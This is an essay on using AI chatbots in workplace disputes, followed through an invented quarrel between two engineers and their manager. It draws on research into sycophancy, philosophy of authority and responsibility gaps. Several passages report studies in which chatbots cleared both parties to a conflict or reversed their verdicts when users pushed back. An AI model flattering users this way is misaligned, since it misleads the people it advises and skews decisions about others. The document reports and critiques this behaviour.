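Suppose Ana describes the failed release to a chatbot. She writes that a colleague changed the code at the last minute, told nobody and now blames her. She asks whether she did anything wrong, but leaves out that she never ran the tests. The chatbot replies that her frustration is understandable and that her colleague should have warned her.

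An hour later, Ben asks the same chatbot. He writes that he fixed an urgent fault and that the colleague who approved the release skipped the tests that would have caught any problem. He leaves out that he told nobody about the fix. The chatbot replies that whoever approves a release is responsible for testing it, and that he acted sensibly. Both engineers arrive at Carla's meeting believing that a neutral system has reviewed the dispute and found them not at fault.

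Part of the cause is what Ana and Ben left out. Even a blunt adviser might have cleared both of them based on the accounts they gave. The chatbot may also have favoured whoever was asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired each post with a version told from the other side. They gave a chatbot one version at a time and asked whether the teller was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs when accessed through the interface for software developers. DeepSeek's consumer app did so in 43%.

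That pattern was unusual. Across the tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces. An employer that tests a model through the developer interface therefore can't assume that the app on its managers' phones will behave the same way.

Clearing both sides isn't always a mistake, however. In one pair of accounts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. A sensible person could hear both accounts and think that neither had done anything very wrong, but the test counts clearing both as sycophancy. The 82.3% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of flattery, but it is still a fair measure of how often two people in a quarrel could each get a favourable verdict.

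Other measures of sycophancy are more doubtful. The benchmark behind this test, ELEPHANT, introduced in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also marks replies down for reassurance and indirect language. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats warmth as sycophancy. In its experiments, deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT's tests, though most failed to give the user appropriate support. For Carla, it matters much more whether the verdict depends on who tells the story than whether the chatbot was kind.

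### What agreement does to a quarrel

Being told that you are right can also make a dispute harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. On forum posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Many of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

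They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to challenge them.

In the third experiment, people whom the chatbot had supported rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those it had challenged, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, where willingness fell by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received support.

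The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. Participants also mostly reported what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many relationships suffered. Even so, the effect in the third experiment came from a single conversation about a real conflict, and an employee with a grievance may have dozens of conversations about theirs.

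People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They rated the supportive replies as better, and often called the chatbot that took their side "objective" or "fair". Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ben has spent an evening with such a chatbot, he may be less willing to admit to the late change, which would make it harder for Carla to mediate the quarrel.

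### When the manager is the user

If Carla asks the chatbot, it is inclined to agree with her. Suttle and Lillis think sycophancy largely disappears when a model sees arguments from both sides, because there is no single user to agree with. But Carla can bring it back by adding that Ben seemed evasive in the meeting.

Arguing with the tool can have the same effect. In another part of their study, Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received that argument with no reminder of its earlier answer, it reached the opposite result in 11% to 18% of trials. When the same argument came as the user's reply to its first answer, it switched in 55% to 66%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 6% to 11% of trials in the same test. With some tools, a manager who dislikes the first recommendation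 can keep arguing until she gets another, and the final text may not show this.

### Evidence that never reached the system

In the same study, the largest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their original answer in 7% to 19% of trials when given the facts and an argument for only one side. DeepSeek's models did so in about three-quarters of trials, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did so in 93%. If Carla gives a weaker tool only Ana's complaint, it will probably agree with Ana.

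Resisting a one-sided argument is easier than noticing that the other side is missing. In these trials, the model could always compare the argument with a neutral summary of the facts, which a real complaint doesn't include. None of these experiments measured whether a model asked to hear from the other person, requested a missing document or declined to decide until it had more information. This is probably the largest gap in the research for disputes at work, because a party often wins by choosing what goes into the file.

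An employer could test for it by taking the file of a closed case that one message settled, removing that message and asking the tool for a recommendation. A good tool would point out that the timeline has a gap, or that nobody has asked Ben for his account, instead of producing a confident finding from the remaining evidence.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Every accuracy figure depends on someone's view of the correct result. In the car accident case, the researchers set the correct answer in advance, but Posner and Saran doubted whether it was the only lawful one. Many workplace disputes are even less clear. Even if Carla established exactly what Ana and Ben did, reasonable managers could disagree about whether a late change without notice deserves a written warning.

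Researchers often use a real tribunal's decision as a substitute for a known correct answer. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) does this to evaluate language models on motor-insurance and internet domain-name disputes. The paper's own example shows a weakness of this method, which is that tribunals can disagree about the same case. A man in India said thieves took his vehicle four days after he insured it, while the insurer said the theft had happened the day before. The first body to consider the claim sent him to the civil courts. The second ordered the insurer to pay, and the third upheld that order. A model that agreed with the first body would be marked wrong, although a real decision-maker had reached the same result.

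Agreement among experts is another substitute, and it has an awkward mathematical limit. Suppose two experienced managers judge the same set of cases, each with two possible outcomes, and agree on 80% of them. If a right answer exists, and the managers are equally accurate and err independently, the accuracy *a* of each satisfies:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8

This gives each manager an accuracy of about 89%. A perfect tool would therefore agree with either manager only 89% of the time, and the employer would record the other 11% as the tool's mistakes. If the managers share a prejudice, the problem is worse, because a tool that copies the prejudice scores higher than one that doesn't.

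One measure of an AI system's judgment is how often decisions made with it are reversed on appeal. Somebody has looked at these cases again, which is an advantage, but the measure covers only the decisions that people challenge. An employee who wants to stay on good terms with a manager may accept an unfair warning. If the person hearing the appeal uses the same tool, a low reversal rate may only show that the tool gave the same answer both times.

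Carla's employer can run some tests of the tool without knowing who was right about the release. It can run a case several times, reverse the order of the accounts, swap the two names, and rewrite both accounts in equally good prose. If the recommendation changes, something irrelevant affected it. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence about the tool's judgment than failing them, since a tool that always blamed the last person to touch the code would pass them all.

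## If an AI system judged better than people, should it decide?

Suppose that Carla's tool passes every test her employer can think of. On 1,000 old disputes in which the truth later came out, it decides 950 correctly, whereas the company's managers decided 850 correctly at the time. Nobody has evidence of such a gap in workplace disputes, but imagining one lets us ask whether good judgment is enough to justify giving AI systems decision authority, separately from how well they judge. The company needs a good reason to leave these decisions with its managers, because doing so means accepting about 100 extra mistakes in every 1,000 disputes, and somebody like Ana or Ben has to live with each of them.

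### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known argument for deferring to a better judge. He called it the service conception of authority, because on this view an authority's job is to help the people under it do what they already have reason to do. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), then modified and defended it twenty years later in *The Problem of Authority*. His main example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision.

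The arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to the two people, such as what each of them promised and did. Raz called this the dependence thesis. An arbitrator who finds against Ben should do so because of what Ben did and what the company's rules required, not because Ana is more likely to resign if she loses.

Under the pre-emption thesis, the decision replaces those reasons. Ben shouldn't weigh the ruling against his own view, because the arbitrator has already weighed the reasons for him. Raz allowed some exceptions, such as when the arbitrator had been bribed or drunk, or when important new evidence turned up. Merely thinking the ruling was wrong wouldn't justify ignoring it, since that would make arbitration pointless.

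The normal justification thesis, as *The Service Conception* restates it, says that someone has this kind of authority over a person only if she conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her when she lets the authority's commands guide her than when she does not. Raz added a condition, often called the independence condition, that excludes matters people had better decide for themselves, even if they decide them badly. Most people would count the choice of a spouse among these matters, even if an algorithm could choose better.

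The invented figures show why Raz needed pre-emption, though it may sound servile. Suppose every dispute has two possible outcomes, and Carla, who is right as often as the average manager, makes her mistakes independently of the tool's. The two will disagree in about 185 of 1,000 cases, and the tool will be right in roughly 142 of these and Carla in 43. If she overrules the tool whenever she disagrees with it, she gets 850 cases right, as many as without it. The company gains the extra 100 correct decisions only if she follows the tool even when she thinks it is wrong.

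She could do better still if she could pick out some of the 43 cases in which she is right, and Raz's exceptions suggest how. If Ben tells her about a phone call that isn't in the file, she has new evidence and should use it. A feeling that the tool has been a bit hard on Ben is a much less reliable sign that she is right.

### Which of Raz's conditions could an AI system meet?

An AI system could satisfy the dependence thesis. It would have to base its decision on the logs, the messages and the company's rules, and on nothing irrelevant. Reversing the order of Ana's and Ben's accounts partly tests this, because who wrote in first has no bearing on whether either deserves a warning.

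Raz's normal justification thesis is harder to apply, because its result depends on whose reasons are at stake. Carla has reasons to treat her staff justly, and by hypothesis she would act on them better if she followed the tool, so the tool has a claim to authority over her. For Ben, the thesis compares the tool's judgment with his own judgment of his own case. Almost any competent outsider would pass that test, including Carla. The thesis could therefore support either Carla or the tool as Ben's decider, and the company can't use it to choose between them. The tool's 100 extra correct decisions are a reason to choose it, but that reason comes from comparing two possible deciders, while the thesis compares a decider with the person subject to the decision.

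Ben also needs a way to find out that the tool is better. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Even if the requirement has faults as a general theory, it is sensible for a tool that an employer has bought. If the vendor keeps the test results secret, Ben has only his employer's word that he should defer. The company could give him a much better reason by letting the union rerun the 1,000 cases.

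The independence condition supports human deciders less than it first appears to. If Carla decides whether Ben gets a warning, Ben isn't deciding for himself any more than he would be if the tool decided. The condition is a better argument for mediation, because Ana and Ben may have good reason to work out for themselves how to handle future releases, even if Carla or the tool could design a better arrangement.

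### Does being right give anyone the right to decide?

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects to Raz that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to give orders. A nutritionist knows better than Ben what he should eat for lunch. Her knowledge gives him a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't entitle her to put a warning on his file for eating badly, which would change his standing whether or not he listened.

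An employer has a fairly good answer. The power to warn Ben comes from his contract and the disciplinary procedure, not from the tool's accuracy. The company already holds that power and is only choosing who or what should exercise it, and accuracy is an excellent reason for that choice. But an employer who gives this answer concedes Himma's main point, because something other than accuracy makes the decision binding. In Raz's own example, too, the two disputants had agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision, so it is hard to tell how much of the arbitrator's authority comes from that agreement and how much from good judgment.

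Other critics think how a decider gained power matters in itself. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis fails as a test of whether a democratic authority is legitimate. A dictator might make wiser laws than a parliament, but citizens could still object that they had no say in them.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, applies a similar idea to AI. He asks what power is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. A good purpose and good results answer only the first question. He also requires limits on the power, rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment, a chance to see the evidence and answer it, and a way to hold the powerful to these standards. Finally, whoever exercises the power must have a right to do so, and he explicitly rejects the view that competence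 is enough to confer that right. When the stakes are high and the power is used to govern, he thinks the right must come from democratic authorisation.

The tool could do well on the "how" question, perhaps better than Carla, because it could apply the same published rules to everyone and show Ben every message it relied on. The "who" question is harder, but the same objection applies to Carla, since Ana and Ben didn't elect her. If an employer's power needs democratic authorisation from its staff, ordinary management lacks it with or without AI.

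Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, offer a way around this. They assume that when a company hires and fires under laws legitimately made by a national government, its power needs no further justification. But they think automation can create a new power relation that does need justifying, either when an outside vendor makes substantive policy choices or when an existing decider's power changes. Suppose the vendor's engineers configured the tool to treat a late change without notice as worse than an untested release. That would be a disciplinary policy that nobody at Carla's company adopted. The company could solve this particular problem by writing the policy itself and making the tool apply it.

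Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that people must be able to establish that power is being used properly and by someone entitled to use it. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell whether that person is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. A company that quietly let its tool decide warnings would have a similar problem, because Ben would receive a letter signed by Carla and couldn't know that the tool had made the decision.

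Another worry, which Lazar points out, is that software can concentrate power even when each decision is small. Carla's prejudices affect one team, but if 5,000 employers buy the same tool, one update by the vendor could change who receives warnings at all of them at once. The tool might still make fewer mistakes in total, but its mistakes would tend to fall on the same kinds of people, who couldn't escape them by changing jobs. This is a good reason to distrust a single average accuracy figure.

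Lazar accepts that a good enough result can sometimes justify power that falls short on "how" or "who", but only if no less objectionable method would achieve something comparable. The obvious alternative is to let the tool advise and Carla decide, but this works well only if she can tell when the tool has missed something. On the figures above, most of the accuracy gain disappears if she overrules the tool freely, and if she always follows it, she isn't really deciding.

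### Must somebody bear the weight of the decision?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that when a decision goes to the core of someone's life, a person must make it and feel its seriousness, even if an AI system would reach the same correct result. No improvement in accuracy could answer this objection. Her examples include a life sentence and the refusal of a life-saving treatment.

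Her argument starts from recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect that people are owed simply because they are moral agents. She thinks that showing this respect requires someone to endorse the judgment for this particular person, knowing how it will affect that person's life. An AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out its answer doesn't show this respect either. Judges and doctors also owe special duties to the defendants and patients in front of them, and she thinks they fail in those duties if they hand the decision over to an AI system.

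Her second argument is about the people who stop deciding. Someone who has to impose a punishment may come to doubt whether it is right. If officials only pass on a system's results, they lose practice in questioning punishments, and citizens may stop feeling responsible for how their society treats people. Similarly, after her third warning for a late change, Carla might notice that the release process is the real problem.

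One weak part of Susienka's case is her objection that AI systems reason from statistics about groups. She writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case". The objection applies to a risk score based on someone's postcode, but a language model can read Ana's and Ben's messages. People can also reason from groups, as a manager does after deciding that "engineers always blame each other".

The main reply to Susienka is that accuracy is also a form of respect. In the invented figures, keeping human deciders means 100 more wrong decisions. If Ben receives one of them, Carla's feeling awful about it is little comfort to him. Many human decisions don't meet Susienka's standard anyway, because a busy manager can issue a warning without thinking about Ben's life. Susienka would presumably reply that Carla ought to meet that standard and that the tool can't.

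Raz asks Carla to set aside her own view of the merits, and Susienka asks her to endorse the result as her own, so she can't fully satisfy both. But she might still take some responsibility for the tool's decision, as people sometimes do for results they wouldn't have chosen. A judge who follows a binding precedent she dislikes can still face the losing party and defend her reasons for following it. Carla could similarly tell Ben why the company relies on the tool, listen to him and check whether it missed anything. The decision wouldn't be her own, because she didn't make the judgment, but Ben would at least have dealt with someone who took him seriously. That may be enough for a first warning, though it seems inadequate for a life sentence.

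### The right to a human decision

Some people use these objections to argue for a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three versions: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide from the start, and a complete ban on machines making certain decisions. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right of this kind. The paper also warns that it will become harder to say which decisions are human as people and AI systems increasingly decide together.

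Susienka supports a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and mistakenly cites Aziz Huq as one of its advocates. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined the possible justifications for a general right and rejected all of them. He instead proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly a decision by a system that meets proper standards of performance, privacy, due process and equal treatment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also says that he found each justification inadequate.

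Huq considered each justification separately. On accuracy, he thought that machines often do better than people on tasks both can perform, and that human review may add mistakes. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentencing differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

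If the aim is to let people take part, he replied, appearing before a hurried official who may dislike you can be more humiliating than dealing with a machine. On the aim of giving people reasons, he said that governments make many decisions without any, and that a machine's designers have already built reasons into it. He accepted that an affected person may know something the system doesn't. But individual appeals also attract people who lost for good reason. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low grades even though the grades are correct. If human reviewers wrongly raise enough of those grades, appeals create more errors than they fix.

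But citing Huq in favour of letting AI systems issue warnings would be just as wrong. He discussed only decisions by the state, and mainly predictions made in large numbers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He excluded ethical and other morally charged judgments, and advised against having machines evaluate employees when there is no good measure of their performance. Whether Ben deserves a warning is a moral judgment about something that has already happened. Huq made the exclusion partly for technical reasons, and language models can now do much more legal reasoning than the systems he had in mind in 2020. This weakens the case for the exclusion, but it doesn't show that language models make good moral judgments.

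One point in his discussion of past events matters for discipline. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can infer that the screen is probably blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were red, the friend would know, but the owner would still guess blue. Suppose that nine out of ten engineers who change code late tell nobody. A tool that relied on that rate to find against Ben would be right in nine out of ten such cases, but it would have found against him even if he had phoned Ana.

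Huq thought the main drawback of such evidence was a loss of deterrence, which is a problem for the state more than for the individual. In a disciplinary case, Ben seems to have a complaint of his own, because nothing he did could have changed the finding. The complaint has little to do with whether a human decides, since he could make it against Carla if she reasoned the same way, but not against a tool that checked the phone records. A company that moved decisions to an AI system could therefore be right in 95% of cases and still treat people unfairly, depending on how the system reached its decisions.

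### From a prison sentence to a written warning

Most of these arguments concern judges, doctors and governments. The stakes are lower for a first written warning, which usually expires, and Ben can appeal against it and keeps his job. Lazar says his standards can be very permissive when the stakes are low. Susienka limits her argument to grave decisions. She thinks these are likely to be those about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. So neither has shown that a person must decide every warning.

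Susienka's argument applies much more strongly to a dismissal than to a warning, because Ben could lose his home or, in some countries, his health insurance. But a warning also matters more than it seems to, because a company often relies on earlier warnings when it dismisses someone. If a tool issued the first two warnings and Carla decides only on the dismissal, most of the case may already be settled.

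Workplaces have an additional reason to have a person decide. Unlike a judge, who will probably never meet the defendant again, Carla has to work with Ben on Monday. A manager gives a warning partly to tell an employee what she expects of him, and that may work better if she has thought about it herself. But working with her employees also makes her more likely to have favourites. Which effect is larger probably varies from team to team, and no general theory of authority can settle it.

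If thorough testing shows that the tool is much more accurate than people, that could justify letting it decide on a minor warning, provided that the company has openly adopted the arrangement, Ben can respond to the evidence, and someone with the power to overturn the decision hears his appeal. The case for letting the tool decide is much weaker for a dismissal, or for any dispute that is mainly about whether the rule itself was fair.

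### Do people see AI decisions as fair?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which people read about legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge and rated their fairness. The researchers varied whether the person affected had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Overall, participants rated the human-led proceedings as fairer. A hearing before the AI judge and a more interpretable decision each narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons participants rated the AI-led proceeding no less fair than a human-led one.

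Participants' preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the AI judge let people speak or understood them. If so, good evidence that a tool is accurate might remove much of the objection to it. Experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues showed that leaving the final say with a human can also close the gap.

Research on personnel decisions gives a compatible explanation. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People saw a decision by an algorithm as less fair than an identical decision by a person, because they assumed the algorithm had ignored context and qualitative information. This study is the closest one here to Carla's case, and it suggests that Ben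 would want to know whether the tool had considered that he was fixing an urgent fault.

The type of dispute also affects how much people trust an AI to decide it. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, although they recognised that algorithms were cheaper and faster. Their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A quarrel about a failed release is partly technical, but if Ana says that Ben has undermined her for months, it becomes the kind of case in which people trust algorithms least.

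Some of the objection is about respect rather than accuracy. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants described people as more compassionate than AI, better at judging intangible factors and more open to negotiation. Some felt that leaving humans out of a decision devalued the person it was about. A Finnish participant wanted "someone who explains it empathically". Carla could explain a decision that way even if she hadn't made it.

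Most participants in these studies judged other people's cases, often imaginary ones. The older experiments also took place before most people had used a capable chatbot. They show what the public expected of AI judges at the time, but they are a poor guide to what Ben would think after a tool had decided his own case in 2026.

### Acceptance is not legitimacy

Even a perfect survey of Ben's colleagues wouldn't show that the company was entitled to let the tool decide. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which depends on what people believe about a power, from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the power is justified. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Automated systems may be especially likely to gain undeserved trust, because they look objective, become part of everyday life and often belong to companies that keep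 the systems' workings secret.

Some writers, including Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, use "legitimacy" only for people's beliefs. Abiri still agrees that performing well is different from having authorisation. He points to social media, which made it far easier for people to publish and organise but still provoked a long conflict over why a few companies should set the rules for speech. An employer could face a similar conflict if its tool made better decisions than its managers but staff had never agreed to its use.

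People may also accept a system because it favours them, so their acceptance doesn't prove that it is fair. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups. If 80% of staff say a disciplinary tool is fair, the company should check how many of them have ever lost a case before relying on that figure.

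The public can also be wrong to reject an AI system. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people choose the pipes, and it found far fewer defective ones. The residents had good reasons to distrust officials, but the change left more bad pipes in the ground. An employer that drops an accurate tool because staff dislike it may likewise make more wrong decisions. Dropping it might still be right, since people who think a process is rigged may stop reporting problems, but the employer should take the extra wrong decisions into account.

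### When people would rather have the machine

People generally prefer a human decider, but distrust of that person can reverse the preference. Jago and Laurin (2022) found that people expected algorithms to discriminate less than humans, and were more interested in being evaluated by an algorithm when they thought they might face discrimination. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) found that people generally preferred humans to allocate scarce resources, even though they considered AI more impartial. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. In four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, Bigman and colleagues (2021) found that emphasising unequal medical outcomes increased support for letting algorithms decide which patients to treat first.

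Susienka accepts that people who have met repeated bias may prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them from having one. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks such results are a reason to ask why people have lost faith in each other, as well as a possible reason to use more AI.

An employee can have good reason to prefer an AI system's judgment to a manager's. If Carla and Ana are close friends, Ben may reasonably think that a tool with no ties to Ana will be fairer to him. But his objection is only to Carla as the judge, so a manager from another department might solve the problem equally well. He should also ask what the tool was trained on. If the vendor fine-tuned it on the company's past disciplinary decisions, it may have learned to favour the same people that Carla and her colleagues favoured.

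The right to opt out doesn't settle who should decide when two people in a dispute want different deciders. A person who asks a bank for a human decision affects mainly herself and the bank. But if Ben wants the tool because he distrusts Carla, and Ana wants Carla because she distrusts the tool, the company can't satisfy both. It could use the tool only when both agree, as the American Arbitration Association does, but then either of them could block it, including whichever one a biased manager would favor.

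## Who is to blame when the AI system judged wrongly?

Whether a company lets Carla or the tool decide, some of its decisions will be wrong. Suppose Ben did tell Ana about his late change, in a message that the AI tool left out of its timeline. The tool concluded that he had told nobody and recommended a written warning. The personnel adviser skimmed the timeline and agreed, and Carla signed the letter. Two weeks later Ben found the message. The company withdrew the warning, but by then his colleagues had heard about it, and he wanted to know who was to blame for the mistake.

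### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the best-known reason for thinking that it might be nobody's fault. He was writing about machines that learn, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a learning system gives a wrong output, nobody had enough control over that output or knew enough to foresee it.
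3. So nobody deserves blame for the harm that follows.

An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe everything it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. Carla's tool may learn nothing new after the vendor installs it, but nobody wrote the rules it uses to pick messages for a timeline, so it raises much the same difficulty.

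The first premise is sound if it allows for careless ignorance. A driver who runs a red light can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know the rule, because she should have known it. Carla didn't know about Ben's message, but if she could have found it by reading the thread for two minutes, her ignorance is part of what she did wrong.

The second premise is plausible for the timeline. The developer's engineers had never heard of Ben, and the vendor couldn't have predicted that the tool would drop this particular message. But Ben's complaint is about the warning, and Carla had plenty of control over that. She could have checked the timeline without understanding the model, just by comparing it with the messages. The argument goes from control over an output to blame for a harm, and that step fails when someone had the time and evidence to catch the error before it caused the harm.

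Matthias addressed this objection in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected the idea because the software was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." This reasoning doesn't fit Carla's company, which bought the tool to save time for managers who could have done the work themselves. It fits better if the company saves time only because managers don't check. The argument is strongest when the tool issues a warning automatically, or when a reviewer has ten minutes and no access to the messages.

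### People who knowingly took the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that people can be to blame for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. Its example is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he had weighed the risk and chosen to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to an officer who arms a child soldier and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, because both can foresee the kind of mistake that will happen, even though they can't know which particular one.

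The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about commanders, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025). Even if a commander can't control the harm a weapon does, she controls the risk of it.

Several people controlled the risk to Ben. Carla decided how much to check. The personnel adviser could have read the thread before agreeing, and her agreement probably made Carla less careful. The employer chose the tool and decided how much time managers had for each case. The vendor couldn't have foreseen that this message would be missing, but it could have measured how often its timelines omit something important and told its customers.

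But taking a known risk isn't always wrong. The driver seems blameworthy partly because he could have taken a bus. Every way of settling disputes risks mistakes, including leaving them to managers. An employer that chose the tool after careful tests showed it made fewer mistakes than the managers did may have taken the best risk available. The chapter allows for this, since it uses "responsible" to describe a candidate for blame or punishment, who may turn out to deserve neither. On its account, a gap may also remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

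Philosophers disagree about what would count as a responsibility gap. In the chapter, finding one responsible person is enough to show that there is no gap. The review article *Responsibility Gaps* instead defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can fairly assign and how much a case seems to call for. Suppose the warning had contributed to Ben's dismissal, and Carla's only fault was to skip one thread at the end of a long day. Her carelessness would rule out a gap on the first definition, but there might still be one on the second, because her fault was small and Ben lost his job.

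Small faults often cause great harm without any AI. A driver who glances at the radio may or may not kill somebody. Himmelreich proposes that a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible, which helps identify what the tool adds. If the personnel adviser had compiled the timeline and carelessly dropped Ben's message, he could have blamed her for that. When the tool drops it, the vendor may be to blame for skipping its tests, or the employer for ignoring the results. If both did their work properly, nobody is to blame for dropping the message. This gap is real but much narrower than the one Matthias described, and Carla is still to blame for her own carelessness.

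The chapter adds that a gap need not be a moral disaster. People use blame to stop the harm from happening again and to affirm the victim's worth, but they can do both in other ways. A programmer may be able to fix the fault, and a funeral honours a dead soldier even if nobody deserves blame for the death. Ben's employer could likewise correct the tool and tell his colleagues that he had done nothing wrong. That would repair most of the damage, but Ben would still lack an explanation from the people who warned him.

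### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, and he argues that people can owe an answer even if they did nothing wrong. It is enough that they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict moral answerability".

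Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. It would be unfair to blame the driver, but if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. For the driver, the next best thing includes telling the parents what happened and acknowledging his part in it.

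Shoemaker, who separates answerability from blameworthiness, disagrees about the driver. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of such cases. The parents do seem entitled to hear from the driver in particular. A sceptic could say that the driver owes them compassion rather than an answer, but any bystander could offer compassion.

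Unlike strict liability in law, where taking care is no defence, strict answerability lets the driver escape blame by showing that he was careful.

Both the tool and the personnel adviser recommended the warning, and Kiener's treatment of causes helps to work out who owes Ben an answer. If Carla relied on both and either alone would have convinced her, the adviser is as answerable as if she alone had recommended the warning. If Carla signed only because the two agreed, the adviser contributed to the warning and still owes Ben an answer, although her duty to give one may be weaker. But if Carla followed the tool and never opened the adviser's email, the adviser didn't cause the warning. Ben could criticise the adviser for careless advice, but she wouldn't owe him an answer about the warning itself.

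A person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it, a point Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Carla therefore can't reduce her duty to Ben by pointing out that the adviser agreed with her.

The people who configured, tested and sold the tool also had a duty to guard against false findings, so on this view they owe Ben an answer too. Kiener sees a dilemma here, because Ben can't realistically question twenty people at three companies, but singling out one of them seems arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody take responsibility voluntarily, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. The volunteer was already answerable along with everyone else, so this isn't a fiction.

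The dilemma is less serious in a workplace than on the road. The disciplinary procedure gave Carla the decision before anything went wrong, so Ben has a good reason to ask her first. She can't tell him why the tool dropped the message, but Kiener doesn't require a technical explanation. She could answer, "I relied on the timeline, I should have read the thread, and I'm sorry." Saying only that the system made an error would not be an answer, since a witness could say the same.

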